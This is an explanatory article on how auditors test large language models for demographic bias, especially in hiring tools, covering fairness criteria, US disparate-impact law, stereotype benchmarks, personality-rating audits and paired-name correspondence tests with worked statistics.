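# Auditing language models for demographic bias, and accountability for the decisions they support

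## What does it mean for a language model to be biased against a group?

Demographic bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model describes people, or in what it recommends for them, that correlates with their sex, race, disability or other group membership. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of existing text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Companies now build these models into tools for medicine, lending and screening job applicants. Academics, regulators and some of the companies audit these systems, which means testing them for bias.

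Bias can mean several things, so auditors need to define it before they start. A model might write demeaning descriptions of disabled people but score their job applications fairly, or it might write respectfully about everyone but mark down job applicants with African American names.

### How developers train a model

LLMs process text as tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he" in the training text, the model predicts that text better by reproducing the pattern. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report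 2026*. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of instructions with good answers, then rewards it for outputs that human raters prefer. At this stage the developer also tries to instil norms of conduct, such as not insulting people for their religion. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the raters' judgements become the "human preferences" that the model learns, though a project manager or client often chooses which values the raters apply.

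Language models can pick up stereotypes early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They gave each checkpoint pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and recorded which one the model treated as more probable. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favoured the stereotype, so 50% means no overall preference. In the smallest version of the open model OLMo 2, the score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level, including through post-training. The model also tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training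 text.

Post-training may therefore leave most of a model's stereotypes intact. However, the evidence comes from small models, with at most 13 billion weights, and from comparing the probabilities of two prewritten sentences. This differs from reading what a finished assistant writes when someone asks it about Italians, since a model can retain an association but rarely express it.

### One application and the software it meets

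Hiring software is seldom a single model that answers yes or no. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 representative works on recruitment systems and divides the process into stages, each of which can go wrong in its own way. A hypothetical applicant might be an engineer who spent two years out of work caring for a child and now wants a senior post.

An LLM may affect this engineer's chances before the job is advertised. A manager types a few lines about the vacancy, and the LLM turns them into an advert and a list of requirements. In Zhao and Wei's fictional example, the manager would like someone with multilingual experience. The danger is that the LLM lists this preference as a requirement and nobody notices.

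Next, the software searches a database of résumés and profiles for a pool of candidates, since recruiters look for people as well as waiting for them to apply. An unusual job title or a scanning error can keep a qualified person out of the pool, and no later stage can correct that. Filters then remove people who fail a fixed condition, such as having permission to work in the country. A careless filter also removes people who left the answer blank.

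If the engineer's application gets through, an LLM may summarise it. A recruiter short of time will read the summary and skip the résumé, so it matters whether the summary mentions the reason for the two-year gap or only the gap. An LLM may also score the application, either with a number or by marking each requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown, and the scores produce a ranking. Companies with heavy traffic often use the LLM only to extract requirements from job adverts and leave the ranking to a smaller, cheaper model.

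Ranking deserves some suspicion because it can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. If the recruiter interviews ten people, the candidate in eleventh place can miss an interview by a hundredth of a point. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, describe this as a gap between predictions and decisions. In their simulations, some models gave two groups nearly the same average score but still selected them at quite different rates.

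Last, an LLM may draft the recommendation to interview or reject a candidate, and perhaps the message to the candidate. A person is supposed to make the final decision. Zhao and Wei found that none of the 40 works they reviewed established that software could safely make that decision alone.

### Two kinds of harm

Allocational harm happens when a system unfairly denies a group's members a job, a loan, medical treatment or some other good. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, for instance by stereotyping or demeaning it. The distinction reached a wide audience through a 2017 lecture by Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, at a large machine-learning conference. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* describes her examples. For allocational harm, she imagined a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. For representational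 harm, she cited a real case in which Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas. Crawford had also set out the distinction that year in a conference paper with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach.

One kind of harm may lead to the other. Crawford's lecture cited a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, which found that searching for a "black-sounding" name brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. These advertisements are demeaning no matter who sees them. If an employer sees them when looking up an applicant, they may also keep that applicant from getting the job.

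Much of the early research measured a stereotype in a model and speculated about its effect on résumé screening without checking that effect. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that their motives were often vague. Twenty-three gave an unclear reason for the work or none, for example by warning that a system might "discriminate" without explaining what would count as discriminating. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motive, but only four of them offered a way to measure or reduce it. Cyberey and colleagues later observed that even those four studied how software guesses people's occupations, which is not a hiring decision.

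Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm as wrong in itself, and stating plainly whom a behaviour harms and why. This advice is also useful for reading audits. A stereotype can be worth removing even if it changes no hiring decision, but a test that finds stereotypes doesn't show how the model affects hiring.

### Three ways to compare groups

For decisions, auditors mostly rely on three comparisons. In the formulas below, P stands for probability and the upright bar means "given that".

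Equal selection rates, which the technical literature calls demographic or statistical parity, require that the tool choose the same share of each group's candidates:

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

US regulators have long used a rough version of this kind of parity, the four-fifths rule, which *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes as a direct measure of it.

Equal selection rates among the qualified require that a qualified candidate have the same chance in either group:

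P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced this criterion under the name equal opportunity.

The third comparison looks at single applications. It requires the same answer when only the cue to group membership changes:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here x is an application, x′ is the same application with, say, a different first name, f is the tool's score and ε is a small tolerance. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) give this formula in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* and describe a failure in which a filter for toxic comments rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

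These comparisons can give conflicting results for the same tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a set of similar jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Three imaginary tools each produce a shortlist.

| What the tool does | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Selection rates (men, women) | Rates among the qualified (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 30 of each sex, but judges women's applications badly | 30, all qualified | 30, of whom 10 are qualified | 30%, 30% | 50%, 25% |
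| Takes half of the qualified people of each sex | 30, all qualified | 20, all qualified | 30%, 20% | 50%, 50% |
| Ignores names and sex, but marks down career breaks | 30, all qualified | 12, all qualified | 30%, 12% | 50%, 30% |

The tool that selects 30 men and 30 women has equal selection rates, but a qualified woman is half as likely to be selected as a qualified man. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to judging a tool by selection rates alone, and they note that the pattern can arise without malice when a developer has little data on one group. Selecting half of the qualified people of each sex fixes this disparity but makes the overall selection rates unequal. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) note in *Counterfactual Fairness* that such criteria can be incompatible in general.

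The tool that marks down career breaks would pass a name-swap test because it doesn't use names. But if women in this pool more often have a break on their résumés, it still shortlists two and a half times as many men as women.

A tool can also fail the swap test and pass all the others. Suppose a warehouse job and an office job each have 50 male and 50 female applicants, with 25 of each sex qualified. The tool adds points for a man's name in the warehouse and for a woman's name in the office. It picks 20 qualified men and 10 qualified women for the warehouse, and the reverse for the office. Across both jobs, it picks 30 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women, and 30 of the 50 qualified people of each sex. These totals show no disparity, but the tool treated women who applied to the warehouse unfairly, picking qualified women half as often as qualified men.

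Two of the comparisons rely on questionable assumptions. Comparing qualified candidates requires knowing who is qualified, and Zhao and Wei warn that recruiters disagree about this and that their past judgements may reflect discrimination. The name swap changes less than counterfactual fairness requires. Kusner and colleagues, who coined that term, ask what decision a person would have received as a member of the other group, allowing everything that membership causes to change as well. The engineer with the two-year gap might have had no gap if she had been a man, but changing the name on her résumé doesn't remove it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes paired résumés as fitting Kusner's definition almost directly, but the fit is only that close if nothing else on the page depends on group membership.

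Whether the tool should mark down a career break is a separate question. *PopResume* (2026) proposes splitting a difference between groups into a part that comes from job-relevant qualifications, which the law may permit, and a part that comes from proxies for group membership, which the law does not permit. Someone still has to decide whether a career break belongs with the qualifications or the proxies.

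### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US employment law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Marking down an application because it bears a woman's name would be a clear case.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The penalty for career breaks could qualify if the employer could not show how an unbroken work history was relevant to the job.

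Name swaps are therefore more relevant to disparate treatment, and selection rates to disparate impact. Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that workers bringing a disparate-impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 first had to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose. The workers then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

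The federal government now wants to narrow disparate impact liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. The office reads disparate impact as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Such opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind the courts. By October the EEOC had submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

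### Who controls what

Four parties are involved in the steps from the training text to the engineer's rejection letter. One is the developer, which trains the underlying model. According to Ziems and colleagues, the developer's main choices are what data to collect and how to filter it, what objective to train the model on, and how to evaluate the result.

The vendor builds the hiring tool, often on another company's model, and sells it. It writes the prompt, selects which parts of a résumé the model receives, converts the answers into scores and designs the screen the recruiter sees. It generally cannot redo the model's pre-training and may know little about it, since most developers of advanced models publish few details. If Yahia and colleagues' result holds for large commercial models, many of the stereotypes were already in the model before the vendor started building the tool.

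The deployer is the employer or other organisation that uses the tool on real people. It decides whether to buy the tool, which requirements to enter, how many candidates go forward and how much time its staff have for checking. An employer that builds its own screening tool on a rented model is both vendor and deployer.

The human reviewer, typically a recruiter, can accept, correct or overrule what the tool proposes. How well they can do this depends on what the vendor's interface shows them and how much time the deployer gives them. Zhao and Wei want reviewers to see the candidate pool, the filters, the evidence and the remaining uncertainty before they authorise anything, and they call approval without this information "decorative approval". A recruiter who sees only the top ten names can remove one of them, but cannot see that the engineer came eleventh.

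## How do auditors measure what models say about different groups?

An LLM describes the engineer before anyone decides on her application. It may summarise her career, explain a score or draft a rejection message, and any of these can suggest that she is anxious, warm or unreliable. Auditors have looked for patterns in how models describe different groups since about 2016. The earliest tests examine numbers inside the software that recruiters never see. Later tests come closer to examining what an assistant writes in actual use.

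### Word associations

Language software represents a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Adding and subtracting these lists can complete analogies. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used one set of embeddings to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" and got "homemaker".

A year later Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a more systematic test. It takes two sets of words, for example career words (A) and family words (B), and calculates an association score for any other word w:

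s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

If men's names score higher than women's names, the embeddings associate men more closely with careers. The test is easy to run and repeat, but it measures only one component of the software. Chatbots answer in sentences, so Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues later adapted the test by asking chatbots to pair words with groups.

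### Question sets

Yahia and colleagues' pairs of sentences about lazy and diligent Italians follow a format that two collections, CrowS-Pairs (2020) and StereoSet (2021), made popular. StereoSet adds a meaningless version of each sentence to check that the model has a basic grasp of ordinary language.

Su Lin Blodgett and co-authors examined these collections in 2021. They found items that didn't make clear which stereotype was being tested or why it would be harmful, and pairs whose sentences differed in more than the group or the stereotype. Even a pair that differs by only one word can mislead. "Diligent" is rarer than "lazy", so a model may assign a higher probability to the sentence with "lazy" whichever nation it is about.

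BBQ, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, tests models with questions about short stories. Each story mentions two people from different groups, and the question might be which of them stole something. Some versions leave out the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. A model gets a worse bias score if it keeps naming the person who fits the stereotype in these versions. Other versions include the answer, to test whether the model accepts a fact that contradicts the stereotype.

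Developers still use BBQ. Anthropic has a section on it in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document that describes how Anthropic tested the model. But BBQ always offers "can't tell" as an answer. A model can learn to pick that answer reliably and still write quite different things about men and women when it isn't given that option.

### Free text

Auditors can also analyse text that the model writes. They might ask for one reference letter for Emily and one for a man with the same record, then count how often each mentions leadership or kindness. Yixin Wan and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that ChatGPT's letters emphasised warmth more for women and leadership more for men. Auditors also commonly ask for a persona, a short description of an invented person. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work by Cheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 wrote more stereotyped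 and less individual personas for marginalised groups than for others.

These texts resemble what people ask models to write, but they are harder to score. Auditors have to decide which words count as warm and whether a warmer letter is worse. Calling a nurse compassionate may help her, but in a surgeon's letter the word may take up space that should have gone to her results.

### Replies to users with different names

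OpenAI's researchers had access to a very large number of real conversations, which outsiders lack. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the opening messages of real chats as if people with other names had sent them, which was possible because ChatGPT can store a user's name. They replayed only each chat's opening message because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else next.

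The researchers used a second language model to check whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, for instance by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time, so such a pair can arise by chance. To account for this, the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that went against the stereotype from the rate of pairs that reinforced it.

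A small change to a prompt can remove such differences. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which it sometimes took to mean education and sometimes engineering. How often it chose each meaning varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared.

On random English prompts, fewer than one pair of replies in a thousand showed harmful gender stereotypes. Story writing, which leaves a model the most freedom, produced the most. On story writing, the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, averaged above 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. In four models tested before and after the reinforcement learning stage of post-training, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. In one pair from before that stage, the question "What is 44:4" produced an answer about infants for Melissa and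 one about chromosomes for Anthony. The finished model's answer for both was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

Yahia and colleagues saw no such improvement from post-training, but they compared the probabilities of prewritten sentences. The replayed chats are better evidence of what users read.

The judging model agreed closely with human raters about gender but less closely about race, so the low figures for racial stereotypes are less reliable. Changing only the name also misses differences between groups in how people write and what they ask about. Despite these limits, OpenAI ran a first-person fairness evaluation for its later model GPT-5.6.

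"First-person fairness" means fairness to the chatbot's user, and a job applicant usually isn't the user. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of Lakisha, who asks a chatbot for a letter recommending Emily for a job. Their test changes Lakisha's name, although Emily has more to lose if the letter is biased.

### A personality questionnaire about a stranger

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested models for trait attribution, which means making a statement about someone's character based on little more than group membership. In January 2026, the researchers gave six models the role of a hiring manager and told them, "You have decided to hire Candidate A." The models then had to evaluate Candidate A, given only whether the candidate was male or female.

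The evaluation used the HEXACO-100, a standard personality questionnaire. Its 100 statements cover honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Sixteen of them measure emotionality, which combines fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The questionnaire also has a version for rating other people, with statements such as "She worries about little things".

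Choi and colleagues had the models answer on a six-point scale with no neutral midpoint, and later converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 5. In every run they shuffled the order of the statements and the meaning of the numbers, so that 2 might stand for "strongly agree" in one run and "disagree" in the next. This meant the models could not rely on high numbers meaning agreement. The researchers repeated the questionnaire 400 times for each combination of model, language and sex, in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese, and collected 1.92 million ratings.

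To express the gap between the sexes they used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (M_women − M_men) / ((SD_women + SD_men) / 2)

M is a group's average score, and SD is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.41 means that a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time, and a d of 2.04 means that she does so about 93% of the time.

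When the audit prompted Claude in Korean, it rated women as more emotional than men with a d of 2.04. In an earlier survey of 347,192 people in 48 countries, who answered the questionnaire about themselves, the gap between women and men ranged from 0.41 in Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. The gaps in the models' ratings ranged from 0.06 to 2.04, a range about two and a half times as wide.

The table shows d for emotionality, with the gap in points on the 1-to-5 scale in brackets. Each gap is the d that Choi and colleagues published multiplied by the spread they published for it.

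| Model | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 (0.41) | 2.04 (0.41) | 1.72 (0.53) | 1.52 (0.36) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 (0.43) | 0.93 (0.23) | 1.47 (0.42) | 1.35 (0.35) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 (0.17) | 0.64 (0.12) | 0.69 (0.24) | 0.81 (0.23) |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 (0.03) | 0.26 (0.06) | 0.52 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.22 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.21) | 0.32 (0.10) |
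| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.16 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.18 (0.06) |
| People describing themselves | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |

Seven of the 24 combinations of model and language lie above Argentina, all from Claude or GPT. Ten lie below Korea, the lowest country. All ten are from the models built mainly for East Asian users, which are DeepSeek from China, HyperCLOVA X from Korea and Syn-Pro, which a Korean and a Japanese company developed together for Japan. Only emotionality had gaps this large. For conscientiousness, which covers being organised and diligent, d stayed between −0.15 and 0.35 everywhere.

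A model's total score can be close to the human one even when the pattern behind it differs. Syn-Pro in Japanese scored 0.54, close to the 0.47 for Japanese people. But it exaggerated the gap in sentimentality (0.63 against 0.39) and rated men very slightly higher on anxiety, where Japanese women rate themselves higher. Translation also changed which statements showed the stereotype most strongly. The statements on which Claude showed the largest gaps in English were mostly the same in Japanese, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). Between English and Korean the correlation was only 0.26, too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 statements.

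### What the fivefold gap measures

Choi and colleagues offer the ratio of 2.04 to 0.41, about five, only as a comparison of sizes. They make clear that it does not show that Claude stereotypes women five times as much as Koreans do, because the Koreans were describing themselves while Claude was describing a stranger.

A closer human comparison is *Gender Stereotypes of Personality* (Löckenhoff, Chan and colleagues, 2014), in which 3,323 people in 26 nations, mostly students, rated the typical man or the typical woman of their country. The study used a different questionnaire, in which neuroticism is the trait closest to emotionality. Raters placed women 0.26 standard deviations above men on neuroticism, and South Korean raters placed them only 0.15 above, while the gap in self-reports was 0.48. Averaged over 30 narrower traits, the stereotyped differences (0.17) were about as large as the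 self-reported ones (0.20).

So people who judge a typical man or woman don't seem to exaggerate much, and replacing the self-reports with human stereotypes might make Claude look worse. But neuroticism only loosely matches emotionality because it leaves out the sentimental side, and the same raters saw larger gaps in openness to feelings (0.45) and tender-mindedness (0.39).

Claude also knew only the person's sex. The prompt required a rating for every statement, even when the model was uncertain, and allowed only numbers in reply. A model could object that a person's sex is weak evidence of whether they cry easily only by rating both sexes alike. Adding a résumé and interview notes might shrink the gap, but the audit didn't test either.

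For the same reason, the study can't show whether models stereotype less once they are told something specific about a person, such as that the person is good enough to hire. Choi and colleagues note that people usually do, and conclude that models don't. But every run mentioned the hiring decision, so there were no runs without it to show whether it softened the ratings.

The biggest problem with d is that it divides by the spread, which in studies of people measures how much individuals differ from one another, but in the audit measures how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. If women's average is 0.4 points above men's, d is 0.67 with a spread of 0.6 and 2.0 with a spread of 0.2. In Korean, Claude gave women 3.22 on average and men 2.81, a difference of 0.41 points, with a spread of about 0.20, so d was about 2.

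Human scores vary far more. In *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence*, a study of about 800 people, women averaged 3.33 on HEXACO emotionality and men 3.00, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.49. Dividing Claude's 0.41-point difference by the human standard deviation gives a d of about 0.8. This is still roughly double the Korean figure, though the spread among Koreans may differ somewhat.

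Averaging partly explains the narrow spread. On single statements, Claude's Korean answers had a standard deviation of nearly 0.6, and d ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. An emotionality score averages 16 such answers, so random variation mostly cancels and the spread drops to 0.20. Differences between people cancel less, because someone who worries about little things will often also panic in an emergency. The 400 repeated runs are therefore more like noisy measurements of a single idea of a woman than answers from different women.

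This also changes the comparison between languages. By d, Claude's stereotype was stronger in Korean (2.04) than in English (1.49), but the gap in points was 0.41 in both. The d was higher in Korean because Claude's answers were more uniform. GPT's gap in Korean was about half its gap in English by either measure. Applying the spread from the 800-person study to the whole table gives the models a range of about 0.04 to 1.0. That is only slightly wider than the range across countries, and no model exceeds Argentina.

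Other findings survive the change of divisor. In Claude's Korean answers, all 16 emotionality statements moved in the same direction. Averaged over the four languages, Claude, GPT and Gemini separated the sexes by 0.33 points and the three East Asian models by 0.08, which is still a fourfold difference. The value of 2.04 is meaningful as well, as a measure of how reliably a change of sex changes Claude's rating. It just isn't a measure of how far Claude exaggerates the difference between real women and men. (Whether a model should reproduce human averages in the first place is a separate question.)

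### From personality back to group

Stereotypes also work in the other direction, when a model infers a person's group from their personality. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent the person behind each one, including age, gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. The questionnaires contained none of these details. GPT-4o had filled them in earlier, in the role of 655 women and 171 men.

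The gender balance of the invented populations varied widely between models. Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, generated only men, while GPT-3.5 generated 91% women. Most of the personas were young, white, highly educated residents of large American cities, and none were Muslim or Jewish.

The researchers then changed the answers so that everyone had the highest possible score for neuroticism, or for psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Maximum neuroticism raised the share of women from 88% to 98% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Maximum psychoticism raised the share of non-binary people from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking high psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they worry that the models treat these groups as disordered.

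The same change also raised the share of GPT-4o's personas who were progressive from 35% to 98% and gave more of them creative jobs. The models may instead have taken the answers as signs of an unconventional person, which would still be a stereotype but a less hostile one. The effect varied by model. Llama 3.2-3B still produced only men, and the share of men rose from 78% to 94% for the larger Llama 3.1-70B. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

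Panda and colleagues gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, with no description of the writer's personality, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, class, location and education. The only sensible response is to decline. GPT-5 nearly always did, while GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 nearly always guessed. When models guessed, they usually chose a white, well-educated city dweller, most often a man.

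Since the prompt asked for a guess, the test partly measures whether models follow instructions. But it does show that some models will withhold judgment when they can, an option GPT-5.2 didn't have in the HEXACO audit. A tool's designer also decides whether to allow that option. If a form requires a score for "emotional stability", every applicant will get a number, even when the model might have answered "not enough evidence" if the form had accepted it.

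These tests don't involve hiring decisions. Candidate A had already been hired in all of Choi's runs, and it is hard to guess how the ratings would have affected her chances if she hadn't been, because an employer might want a nurse who feels other people's pain but a bailiff who doesn't. To find out whether such ratings matter, auditors have to have a model choose between applicants and record whom it picks.

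## How are a model's decisions tested for bias, and what can distort the test?

An auditor can test whether a hiring tool would treat the engineer differently if she were a man by submitting her application twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, and comparing the answers. This is a correspondence audit, a test using applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership. Social scientists ran these audits on people for about fifty years before anyone ran them on language models, and auditors of models still use the social scientists' designs and lists of names.

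### Experiments on human employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 made-up résumés. They usually sent four to each employer, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. They checked the names by asking people in public places around Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in birth records but which many of the people they asked did not identify as Black names.

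Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Stronger credentials raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-named applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-named applicants.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Within 30 days, the companies had contacted about 25% of applicants with white-sounding names and 23% of those with Black-sounding names, an overall gap of 2.0 percentage points before statistical adjustment and 2.1 after.

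Companies varied widely around that average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who pools results from many kinds of job can similarly miss opposite biases in a model because they cancel out, as with the imaginary tool that favoured men for the warehouse and women for the office.

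Neither team could send an employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion, so both assigned names to different résumés at random and relied on a large number of applications to even out the differences. Testing a model is easier because it has no access to earlier requests unless the software around it passes them on. An auditor can therefore submit one application under many names, changing only the name.

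### An audit of teaching applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, audited language models using real job applications. They used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, and transcribed the interviews with software.

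The researchers first had GPT-3.5 score the unaltered applications from 1 to 5, and compared the selection rates that different cut-offs would produce. If the district took only applicants who scored 5, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than white applicants. If it also took those who scored 4, white applicants had higher rates. With a cut-off of 3, the rates were about equal. These estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones couldn't have shown whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications. Separating these explanations required applicants who differed only in demographic group.

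They removed each applicant's name, title and pronouns, along with other clues such as the college attended or a mention of a husband, and wrote in a new identity. They picked the 20 full names most typical of each combination of four races and two sexes from North Carolina's public voter file. They chose the college at random from three similar Texas universities. This produced eight versions of each application, or 6,408 in all.

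Next they checked that the models detected the change by asking them to state each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity. Without this check, equal scores might only mean that a model had not detected the change in names.

The main prompt contained the job requirements, the résumé and the interview transcript. The model had to summarise the applicant's qualifications in writing, then score experience, professionalism and fit, and finally give a recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers analysed only the recommendation. Because the eight versions of an application share its strengths and weaknesses, the researchers treated them as a cluster, rather than as eight unrelated people, when calculating the uncertainty.

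The eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern stayed much the same in further tests where the researchers reworded the prompt four times, left out the interviews, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

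### Counting the pairs that disagree

Many tools give a yes or a no instead of a score. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 applications to such a tool, each under one name from group A and one from group B, and gets these invented results:

| | B selected | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A selected | 300 pairs | 40 pairs |
| A rejected | 20 pairs | 640 pairs |

The tool selected 34% of the A versions and 32% of the B versions. The whole gap comes from the 60 pairs in which only one version succeeded:

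gap = (40 − 20) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points

In the other 940 pairs, both versions got the same answer. Those pairs add equally to each group's total, so they cancel out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. They count towards the 1,000 in the denominator but give no evidence about which group the tool prefers. If the tool had selected both versions in 900 of these pairs and neither in the other 40, the gap would still be 2 points.

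McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no answers, therefore uses only the 60 pairs that disagree. If names made no difference, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect a split of about 30 to 30. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 60 = 6.0

Here b is the number of pairs that favour only A, c is the number that favour only B, and subtracting 1 corrects for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 6.0 or more about 1.4% of the time, so the tool probably prefers group A.

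Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor ignored the pairs and compared 340 out of 1,000 people with 320 out of another 1,000, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

Bertrand and Mullainathan counted human employers' responses in a similar way. Of 1,323 job advertisements, 1,166 led to equal treatment, mostly because no applicant got a call. In the rest, 111 employers favoured the white-named applicants and 46 favoured the Black-named ones. McNemar's formula gives about 26 for these numbers, far more than chance would explain.

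### Listing order and forced choices

Some tools compare candidates directly, which introduces new problems, such as a bias toward whoever is listed first. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked who was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions and 30,800 requests, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time.

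If an auditor always listed the woman first, a model that picks the first candidate 63.5% of the time would appear to have a large bias toward women, even if it had no preference between the sexes. Rozado avoided this by keeping the résumés in place and swapping the names, so that each sex came first equally often. Balancing the order makes the measurement fair, but the person listed second is still at a disadvantage. If a real tool lists candidates alphabetically, the model's preference for the first candidate could also become an ethnic bias, because surnames differ between ethnic groups.

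Rozado also had the models rate the same résumés one at a time, from 1 to 10. The advantage for women almost vanished (d = 0.09), and no single model showed a significant difference. A forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a large majority, because a model that would score one candidate 8.01 and the other 8.00 still has to pick one, and it may pick the higher-scoring candidate every time.

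Rating résumés one at a time is the more relevant test for software that scores each applicant separately, while the forced choice is more relevant when a recruiter asks a chatbot to decide between two finalists. Rozado's résumés were also unusually similar, because language models wrote them from similar prompts. A slight preference for one sex would probably change fewer decisions if the applicants clearly differed in quality.

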